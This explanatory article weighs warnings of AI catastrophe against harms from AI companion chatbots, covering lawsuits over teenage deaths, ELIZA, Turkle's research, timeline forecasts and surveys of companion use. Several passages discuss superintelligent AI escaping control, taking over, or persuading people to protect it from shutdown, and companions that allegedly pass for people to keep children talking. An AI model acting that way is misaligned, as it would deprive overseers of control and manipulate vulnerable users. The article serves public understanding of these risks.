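# Distant and present dangers of AI: do warnings of catastrophe divert attention from the harms of AI companions?

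## What is the dispute about, and where did it come from?

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which danger should come first. Some describe it mainly as a future catastrophe, in which systems far more capable than today's escape human control and humanity dies out or can no longer decide its own future. Others describe it mainly as harm that products already on sale do to their users, and since about 2024 one of their leading examples has been the chatbot that a person treats as a friend, a therapist or a lover. Many of those who worry about chatbots also complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the people whom AI hurts now. Scholars were making that complaint before today's chatbots existed, but they had quite different harms in mind.

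### Two warnings on one day

On 16 September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that "it" means artificial superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky argue, roughly, that engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their inner workings, and that nobody can tell by inspecting a trained system what it will end up pursuing. In their view, a system that outthinks people and pursues something they do not want would have a use for the land, energy and materials that keep people alive, and people could not stop it.

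On the same day, Megan Garcia of Florida testified to a US Senate subcommittee about her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at age fourteen. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional personas, and had grown attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. In a lawsuit filed in October 2024, Garcia said he had withdrawn to his bedroom and given up basketball, and she accused the company of making its bots pass for people to keep children talking. The company settled in January 2026, so her accusations never went to trial. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, the MIT researchers Turkle and Pataranutaporn put the app's users at more than 20 million and warned that it is dangerous to presume a chatbot cares, because it can only perform emotion.

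Soares and Garcia could both be right, but they differ in *framing*, meaning what they present as the problem, its cause and its remedy. Soares describes a machine that nobody can control, produced by a race among developers, and calls for an international halt. Garcia's concern is a product designed to attract children; she attributes the problem to a company's design choices and proposes liability and age limits as the remedy. The *long-horizon framing* describes AI danger mainly as a future catastrophe caused by much more capable systems, and the *near-term framing* describes it mainly as harm that existing or soon-to-exist products do to people and society.

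*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived its arrival. *Catastrophic risk* is broader and covers any harm on a very large scale, including extinction, though lawmakers set their own thresholds for it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a chatbot that harmed a thousand children separately might never meet that threshold.

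An *AI companion* is a chatbot, toy or robot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Some companies sell products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT also counts when someone uses it that way. Whether a program is a companion therefore depends partly on its user, which makes companions hard to count.

### Why companions became cheap and convincing

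Toy makers and programmers sold electronic companions for decades before any could hold a conversation. Large language models changed that. These programs learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, and developers then train them further on people's ratings of their replies, which tends to make them agreeable. The makers of a companion app don't have to write every line, as the makers of talking dolls did, because a one-paragraph description of a character, with a name and a temperament, is enough to keep the model in role for hours.

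A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers therefore save facts and summaries from earlier chats and feed them back in with the user's next message, so that the companion can, for example, ask how an exam went. Companies treat this as a selling point. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick reports that Character.AI advertises bots that "hear you, understand you, and remember you". He lists Kindroid and Nomi among its competitors and notes that such services charge monthly fees.

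In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that speaks aloud, with pauses and catches in its voice that resemble concern. That June, Sherry Turkle, the MIT sociologist and clinical psychologist who had co-written the warning about Character.AI, tried it in front of her old classmates at a Harvard/Radcliffe reunion. She recounts in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* that she held up her phone and told the program that the reunion was emotionally difficult and that she had not slept. A resonant male voice sympathized and told her to take care of herself. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear us. In the following days her classmates, many of whom had lost partners or were ill, asked her to help them put the program on their phones.

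AI companions also became much cheaper to run. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that between November 2022 and October 2024 the cost of running a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from 20 dollars to 7 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At the lower price, an evening of messages costs the provider a few cents, even though the model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. Providers can therefore offer a companion at all hours for very little money, and no human listener, paid or unpaid, can match that availability.

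### ELIZA, robot pets and robot carers

People became attached to talking machines long before the machines were convincing. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords from a small dictionary, applied a rule for that keyword, and printed the user's own words back, rearranged, usually as a question. ELIZA had no model of depression or families, but it could respond to mentions of both. In a session that Gleick reproduces, a user typed that he was terribly depressed, and the program printed a question about whether that was why he had come. When he mentioned his wife, it printed a request to hear more about his family.

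Users were enthralled anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary knew how the program worked, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could converse with it in private. He later wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was also troubled that people began to discuss replacing psychiatrists with computers, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. Computer scientists now call the tendency to infer a mind from a program's output the ELIZA effect.

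The secretary's case and a much more recent one are both evidence against the obvious remedy, which is to explain to people that nobody is there. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which he had renamed Claudia. Gleick observes that Dawkins knows the philosophical literature on consciousness. Dawkins still reported that he totally forgets he is talking to a machine, and that he keeps his doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. He is plainly attached to Claude, whether or not he is wrong about it.

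Turkle arrived at MIT in the 1970s and began to study how computers change people's ideas about themselves. From the late 1990s she studied a new class of object in homes and care settings. The first was the Tamagotchi, a digital creature in a plastic egg that its owner had to feed and clean up after. Then came Furbies, the doll My Real Baby, Sony's robot dog Aibo, and Paro, a robot seal designed as company for old people. She called them "relational artifacts", meaning computational objects that present themselves as caring. Turkle concluded that the Tamagotchi, by needing care, drew people in more powerfully than ELIZA had by appearing to listen. She says that people love what they nurture, and she calls their love for these objects "unrequited".

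In December 2008, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called in *Science* for international guidelines on service robots. He noted that robots were 80% cheaper in 2006 than in 1990, and that forecasters expected sales of service robots to reach 11.5 million within two years. He feared that without guidelines, the military, industry and "busy parents" would decide how to use them. In the research he cited, most children bonded with a robot and preferred it to a teddy bear. He did not object to this in small doses. But the university's release *British scientist warns we must protect the vulnerable from robots* (2008) reports his worry that, because robots can keep a child from physical harm, parents could leave children with them for many hours a day, or even for days. Nobody knew how such isolation would affect a child's development. He saw a similar danger for old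 people, whom families and institutions might leave entirely in the care of machines.

Turkle and Sharkey describe different mechanisms of harm. In Sharkey's account, the harm comes from the absence of people, which the robot only makes possible, so a child with a robot and an attentive family is at little risk. Turkle argues that the relationship itself does the damage by changing what a person expects of others, which could happen even to someone surrounded by other people. Much of the later evidence on companions bears on only one of these claims.

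### From Hawking's warning to the extinction statement

Warnings about the long-term dangers of AI reached a mass audience in 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. In October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak, which was a basic form of AI.

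That same October, Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, asked whether a robot could empathize with an old person as a human carer can, and whether people should trust its manufacturer with such a role. Noel Sharkey and his colleague Amanda Sharkey wrote the article for the magazine of Chatham House, a London institute of international affairs, and reached far fewer people than Musk did. Their smaller audience does not show that Musk drew readers away from them, and nobody prominently made that kind of accusation for another two years.

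Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published a comment in *Nature* in October 2016 headed "There is a blind spot in AI research". They argued that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This is an early and clear version of the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to the harms AI does now. Crawford and Calo were concerned with systems that police, courts and hospitals had begun to rely on, such as software that scored defendants on their likelihood of reoffending, and they asked for research on how such tools affect communities. They did not discuss AI companions, and the people they described as distracted were researchers. Later critics have said the same of the public, legislators and research funders,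 and each of these further claims needs its own evidence.

Nigel Shadbolt, a professor of computer science at Oxford, discussed both AI catastrophe and AI companions at the Hay Festival in 2018. The NZ Herald reported that he told the audience machines were not going to "wake up" or become "super-capable", and that they should fear natural stupidity instead. He said people would empathize with devices like Amazon's Alexa, which would soon keep them company "from cradle to grave", and would become "extraordinarily attached" to them even though "there's nobody at home in the circuits". He mentioned a memorial in Japan earlier that month, where owners wept as Buddhist monks led a service for 114 defunct Sony robot dogs.

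Half of this has held up very well. The other half depended on the premise that engineers were building only narrow systems and had no idea how to transfer ability from one task to another. That is no longer true, because a single language model now writes software, proves theorems and acts as a devoted friend. Shadbolt also conflated the question of whether a machine becomes conscious with the question of whether it becomes super-capable. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument requires only super-capability, and people can form the attachment Shadbolt foresaw with a machine that is neither, as ELIZA had already shown.

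The argument became a public quarrel in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

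The executives' names caused much of the dispute. Critics asked why people who believed this kept building AI, and some suspected that warning of a product's godlike power was also a way to advertise it. In an editorial that June, *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI posed risks today. The harms that critics set against extinction were mostly similar to those Crawford and Calo had raised: discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and the treatment of low-paid workers who label data. Critics seldom mentioned companions, although in March the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* had reported the suicide of a man who had confided for six weeks in a chatbot named Eliza on an app called Chai.

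By the end of that year, Turkle was arguing that companions belonged on the list. The Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reported in December on her keynote at a conference on AI and democracy, where she asked people to think less about what AI can do for them and more about what it is doing to them. She connected the harm to individuals with a harm to democracy, which depends on listening to people who disagree. That involves friction, and people used to a companion without friction get out of practice. The conference's organizers wanted a movement to control AI "before it controls us", so both framings were presented at the same event without visible conflict.

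### Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy*

Turkle (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, makes the fullest case against companions. Little, Brown published the book on 29 September 2026, a year after it published Yudkowsky and Soares. Turkle follows people from childhood through adolescence, love and work to death. Her first charge is that a chatbot deceives people when it uses the word "I", because it is claiming to be somebody. In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she called this "the original sin of chatbots". She argues that people respond to an "I" by instinct, while the program does not care whether they get up from the conversation to cook pasta or to kill themselves.

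Turkle's second charge is that people who get used to "pretend empathy" come to think it is empathy enough, and then begin to judge one another by it. They "start to be disappointed with people when they don't behave like chatbots", she told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein, according to MIT News' *Is It a Relationship if No One's on the Other Side?*. On this argument, people learn to deal with others by putting up with the boredom, misunderstanding and demands of human relationships, so children who grow up with a companion that asks for nothing may never learn how. MIT News noted that Turkle allowed in a radio interview that a relationship with a chatbot can do some good, though she thinks it sets expectations that no friend can meet.

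Turkle relies on interviews and observation, and she argues from cases. In one, which the essayist Jeannette Cooperman (2026) retells in *Artificial Intimacy*, an eight-year-old boy in Chicago talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and so thinks of all three as personalities he can reach by phone. No questionnaire would have turned this up, because nobody would have thought to ask. Interviews are good for learning what a companion means to a person and for suggesting ways it might do harm. But this case can't establish whether the boy will grow up less able to deal with people, or how many children share his confusion.

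Turkle has also experienced what she studies. Her mother died in 1968, having hidden her cancer from Turkle. More than half a century later, a research associate fed Turkle's memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play her mother. Jimmy So (2026) writes in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* that the result was sentimental and full of clichés, and that Turkle knew exactly what it was. Yet she could not take her eyes off the screen, and kept asking it questions such as why her mother had left her father. Her experience, like that of Weizenbaum's secretary, shows that a person can be drawn in by a program while knowing what it is, but it does not show that the program harmed her.

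Some claims in Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* go well beyond what interviews can establish. "In case after case", Turkle writes in a passage that Cooperman quotes, the chatbots that companies had optimized for empathy and engagement "did the most harm". To support that comparison, Turkle would need to know how many people used each kind of chatbot and came to no harm, which a collection of bad cases leaves out. The publisher goes further in its summary of the book, describing companions as "producing a generation more alienated, depressed, and lonely than ever before". But lonely people may simply be more likely to seek out a chatbot, and to tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow the same people over time or assign chatbot use at random. The publisher also puts the share of teenagers who "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support" at over 70%, without giving a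 source. The figure resembles one from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, but the 72% in that survey were teenagers who had used an AI companion at least once, whether or not they relied on it.

She told *Wired* that in every serious interview, people say they use chatbots to practise for a talk with a boss, a lover or a teacher. She calls this a myth. MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’* quotes her as saying that amid "total acceptance", the chatbot "becomes the endgame". It is quite an interesting finding that people keep giving this reason, but her view that they are fooling themselves is a hypothesis, which somebody could test by checking whether the conversation with the boss ever takes place.

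There is little evidence that Turkle is a leading proponent of the distraction hypothesis, although her subject might suggest it. In her preface she calls the discourse around generative AI "hyperbolic" and contrasts it with a language of empathy and conversation that is "granular, humble, and concerned with the day-to-day". Her two examples of hyperbole are that everyone is leaving for the metaverse and that AI will bring "the end of human relevancy". The first is a sales pitch and the second could be either a boast or a warning, but neither is about extinction, and she does not say there that such talk diverts attention from her own concerns. A writer for a speakers' agency did remark after one of her talks, in Connect Speakers Bureau's *The Human Cost Of Talking To Machines*, that her focus was not on the coming of superintelligence, but the writer drew that contrast, not Turkle.

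She seems willing to talk to people on the other side of the supposed divide. On 22 October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, published a podcast episode with her called *Artificial Intimacy*. The invitation proves little about anyone's opinions, but the opponents she names are other groups: engineers who treat conversation as a transfer of information, companies that offer a chatbot as the cure for a loneliness they helped to cause, and, as she told Laine Perfas, a society that cuts funding for therapy and social work while it pays for data centers.

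## Which dangers are near, and which are far?

People who call an AI issue "near-term" or "long-term" are usually describing more than its timing, such as how powerful a machine would have to be and how sure anyone can be of the harm. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the definitions then in use and found that a single author could define the two terms by different criteria. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced.

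Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* is how advanced a system must be before the problem arises, *impacts* is how soon people feel the effects, *extremity* is how large the harm is, and *certainty* is how well anyone understands it. In their view, extremity and certainty mostly explain why researchers choose different problems. Some pick a problem because the harm could be enormous and others because they can already study it, and it is hard to find a problem that meets both criteria.

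Mixing these up leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to start work on the problem.

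A rough placing of four dangers on these dimensions shows how badly the two labels fit:

| Danger | How capable must the system be? | When does the harm come? | How severe is it? | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot-linked death | Chatbots on sale are enough | Now | Fatal, one user at a time | The deaths are certain, the chatbot's share in causing them is disputed |
| A generation's weaker social skills | Chatbots on sale are enough | Over ten to thirty years | Perhaps modest for each person, but across millions | Low, since no adult has yet grown up with such companions |
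| An AI-assisted cyberattack | Existing systems are enough, and better ones could do more | Now and later | From stolen data to failed power supplies | High for ordinary attacks, lower for catastrophic ones |
| Loss of control to superintelligence | Well beyond today's public systems | Disputed, from within a year to never | Up to human extinction | Low, since there is no precedent |

The chatbot-linked death is near on almost every count, and loss of control used to be far on every count, which is presumably why people choose them as examples. The other two don't fit either label. The date for loss of control has changed more than any other entry since Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote.

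### Why "decades away" is out of date

In the 2010s, researchers generally expected human-level AI to be decades away, including many who were worried about it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* cited a survey in which the median expert expected it around 2040 to 2050, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Later surveys asked machine-learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task. In 2016, respondents gave it even odds of arriving by 2058. A 2019 survey got much the same answer, but *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when its researchers resurveyed people from the 2016 survey, those respondents' combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The preliminary figure in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) was 2059.

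After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the next large survey gave a median of 2047, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as a shift of thirteen years in a single year. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was still only 5%.

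The warnings of 2026 depend on whether AI can automate AI research. In September, twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They included Hinton and Bengio, but also OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They define an *intelligence explosion* as AI systems taking over the work of building better AI systems and compressing years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people do frontier research today, but an AI system that matched them could be copied, and one leading company's computers might run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

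Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on *r*, their term for the return to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each round of research improves the AI researchers enough to make the next round faster. Dong (董), in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, gives the paper's central estimates as roughly 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If similar returns held after full automation, progress could become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half. That is a large assumption, because the data come from years when people did the research. According to Jeong (정, 2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, the paper's authors think AI could, within two years, automate most research projects that now take months, and they name human extinction as the most extreme result of losing control.

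Developers reported that the process had begun. Anthropic said that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI said its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. Companies have reasons to make such claims, so an outside check was useful. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent a small team to Anthropic, where it spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

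The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative.

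It changed forecasters' predictions anyway. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A week later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes extinction seriously, was a little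 less alarmed, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and calling loss of control of the future that year realistic but unlikely.

These people are not all forecasting the same event. Mowshowitz distinguishes between AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. A forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027 is compatible with the other events happening much later or never. News coverage tends to omit this distinction. In September, Brown (2026) told a Florida television station's audience in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

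There are good reasons to treat the newest dates with caution. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back and forth. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that *AI 2027*'s lead author had pushed his forecast back. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had brought the dates forward again, and in November the group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, its most aggressive forecaster had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. The group says METR's report was the biggest single influence on its new dates, so the two are far from independent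 evidence.

Developers have also missed their forecast dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk's forecast of a system more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's forecast of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. When Musk's date passed, models still failed at many things people do easily.

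Experts in general still expect artificial general intelligence to be decades away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined it as a system that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job at no more than five times the cost of their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. But these experts may be underestimating the pace of progress. They also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

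People like Christiano are worried about something less than decades away, but it is wrong to say that experts agree with him.

### Is the danger still remote?

Sceptics make two arguments, one about how far AI has come and the other about whether even a very capable system could destroy us. Brookings' July commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) concentrates on progress. It cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. It says returns from larger training runs were diminishing, and recent gains were confined to fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. It calls superintelligence "remote" and finds "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

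The claim about research has failed. By August 2026 Anthropic's systems were doing about a quarter of its research and development work under light supervision, and METR's visit supports the view that this sped the company up. The point about checkable answers has held up better, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks of that kind, and nobody knows how far it applies to messier work. The survey question was whether scaling alone would be enough to reach general intelligence. A researcher could answer no and still expect general intelligence soon, because companies can change their methods.

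Brookings also advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent risks, because the danger was distant and there was "still plenty of time". Anyone who gives the same advice at the end of 2026 needs another reason for it.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in reply to the 2023 extinction statement. Their argument does not depend on slow progress, since they grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. They still think extinction extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips, mines and cables, and a superintelligent system would see that it needed us. Before it could do without us, somebody would have to automate the whole chain of production. Robotics lags far behind software, so people would see this coming and could intervene at many points.

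This is a better argument, and the events of 2026 have not refuted it. Being able to write research code doesn't enable a system to build a power station. The argument also addresses the worry that AI abilities can appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that abruptly became good at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, but changing a prompt can't create an automated mining industry.

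But this argument applies much more to extinction than to control. A system could depend on people for decades and they could still be unable to switch it off or overrule it, for instance because it had persuaded enough of them to protect it. Richards and colleagues consider this possibility and recommend training the public to resist manipulation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That seems a weak defence against a superintelligence, especially for people who already regard a chatbot as their closest friend.

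AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, objects more to the reasoning behind the warnings than to the warnings themselves. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but refuse to focus solely on general intelligence. They accuse those who predict it of *technological determinism*, for treating superintelligence as inevitable when societies could decide whether to build it. They also complain of false precision, because probabilities for an unprecedented event are personal judgements, yet forecasters treat them like the odds of a coin toss. When even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by countless future generations, the product outweighs any injustice to people now alive. Loi and colleagues say this arithmetic only seems neutral, because rights and dignity are hard to include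 in it. They fear it pushes aside immediate risks, including emotional manipulation by AI.

The charge of false precision looks fair given how much the AI Futures Project's numbers jumped. The charge of determinism is harder to support, since the group's forecast assumes that nobody slows development down and the group urges companies to slow it. Multiplying by future generations also matters less than it did, because someone who believes there is a serious chance of catastrophe by 2030 can appeal to the interests of people already alive, including today's children. That person may well be wrong about the chance, but the error would be about the facts rather than about how to count future lives.

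### Companion harms that take a generation to appear

Some of the harms that people call "near-term" would emerge slowly, such as those Turkle fears for children who grow up with undemanding AI companions. The eight-year-old she describes in Chicago will not be twenty-eight until the 2040s, and only around then could anyone see how he manages a marriage or a quarrel at work. Researchers can measure loneliness or classroom behaviour sooner, but these are stand-ins for what worries Turkle. By the time these children are adults, there may be few people of the same age who grew up without AI companions and could serve as a comparison group.

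In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought AI would make people in the United States worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, were about evenly split, with 50.9% expecting this. The experts were otherwise fairly optimistic, and most expected AI to make people better at solving problems. These answers are opinions about AI as a whole, so they don't show what effects companions in particular will have.

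In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers who conflated AI's capabilities with its impacts would neglect the long-term effects of present-day systems, such as entrenched inequality and changing norms of privacy. The long-term effects of AI companions now belong on that list. If many such effects together weakened a society's ability to govern itself, they could contribute to what some scholars call accumulative risk, the risk that smaller harms build up to a catastrophe.

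A harm that appears late can still call for early action. Children are exposed to AI companions now, even if the effects show up later, and a parent or regulator who waits for proof will be too late to protect them. People who fear superintelligence make much the same argument for acting before anyone builds it. In both cases people have to decide before the evidence is in, so it is odd to set concern about companions apart on the grounds that "we can already see it."

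### What the labels imply about people

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for two reasons. First, they are inaccurate, since discrimination and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may do serious harm within a decade. Second, "near-term" can belittle people who prioritise such problems by suggesting they are short-sighted, while "long-term" can sound self-congratulatory, as though the people who adopt it see further than everyone else.

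"Long-term" can also be an insult, because people can easily hear it as "speculative". Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody had set foot there. Ng's joke is about how certain the danger is and whether work done today could help, but someone who hears the danger called "long-term" could take the joke to be about when it will arrive.

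The names "safety" and "ethics" are not much better. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling only one side "safety" implies that a biased policing system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it misidentifies. Calling the other side "ethics" overlooks that concern for future generations is also an ethical view. They fear that these labels sort people into camps and make it harder to notice those who hold views from both, such as a researcher who wants strict rules for children's chatbots and a halt to superintelligence.

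## What harm do AI companions do, and how good is the evidence?

Nobody can yet know how growing up with AI companions will affect people, but researchers have begun to measure the effects on users over weeks and months. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts people as harmed if a companion leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. For example, a widower may be better off with Replika than alone, but worse off than with a version that didn't keep him up late. Most of the research compares having a companion with not having one, while the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths depend largely on the comparison with a more responsible design.

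### How many people rely on one?

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Исследование* (Век, 2026) gives the sample size as 15,925. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

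People who say they have used AI as a companion may have done so for one evening or every night for a year. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, better distinguishes occasional from regular use. Among those who used AI at all, 37% had at some point discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, 13% did so at least once a week, and 5% did so every day. As a share of all the children, that is roughly 11% weekly and 4% daily. Nationally, 4% would be well over a million children. Asked whom they would go to first with a personal problem, 5% chose a chatbot, but the figure was 16% among children who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten.

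Other surveys show the same gap between trying a companion and relying on one. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* breaks down Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of teenagers, and Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) covers young adults in Britain. A 2026 poll of American adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center produced a far higher figure than the surveys cited in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

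| People surveyed | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17 (CSBA) | 72% had ever used an AI companion | 52% did so a few times a month or more, 13% daily |
| US AI users aged 9 to 17 (Common Sense Media) | 37% had ever discussed feelings or problems with AI | 13% did so at least weekly, 5% daily |
| UK adults aged 18 to 24 (Autonomy) | About 80% had ever interacted with an AI companion | About 40% were regular users |
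| US adults (Imagining the Digital Future Center; Nguyen and colleagues) | 27% of internet users had social interactions with AI | 4% used chatbots for companionship |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from wording. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also turned to them for company or at times of stress, worry or loneliness. A fifteen-year-old in Texas told the reporter that he had kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. That category would include both him and a child who believes a chatbot is her boyfriend.

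### How could a companion hurt someone?

Friends usually become close by trading confidences, with each taking a small risk. A chatbot can generate a confession, but it has no secrets and risks nothing, so only the user is disclosing anything. On this account, people who confide in a companion as they would in a friend don't get a friendship in return.

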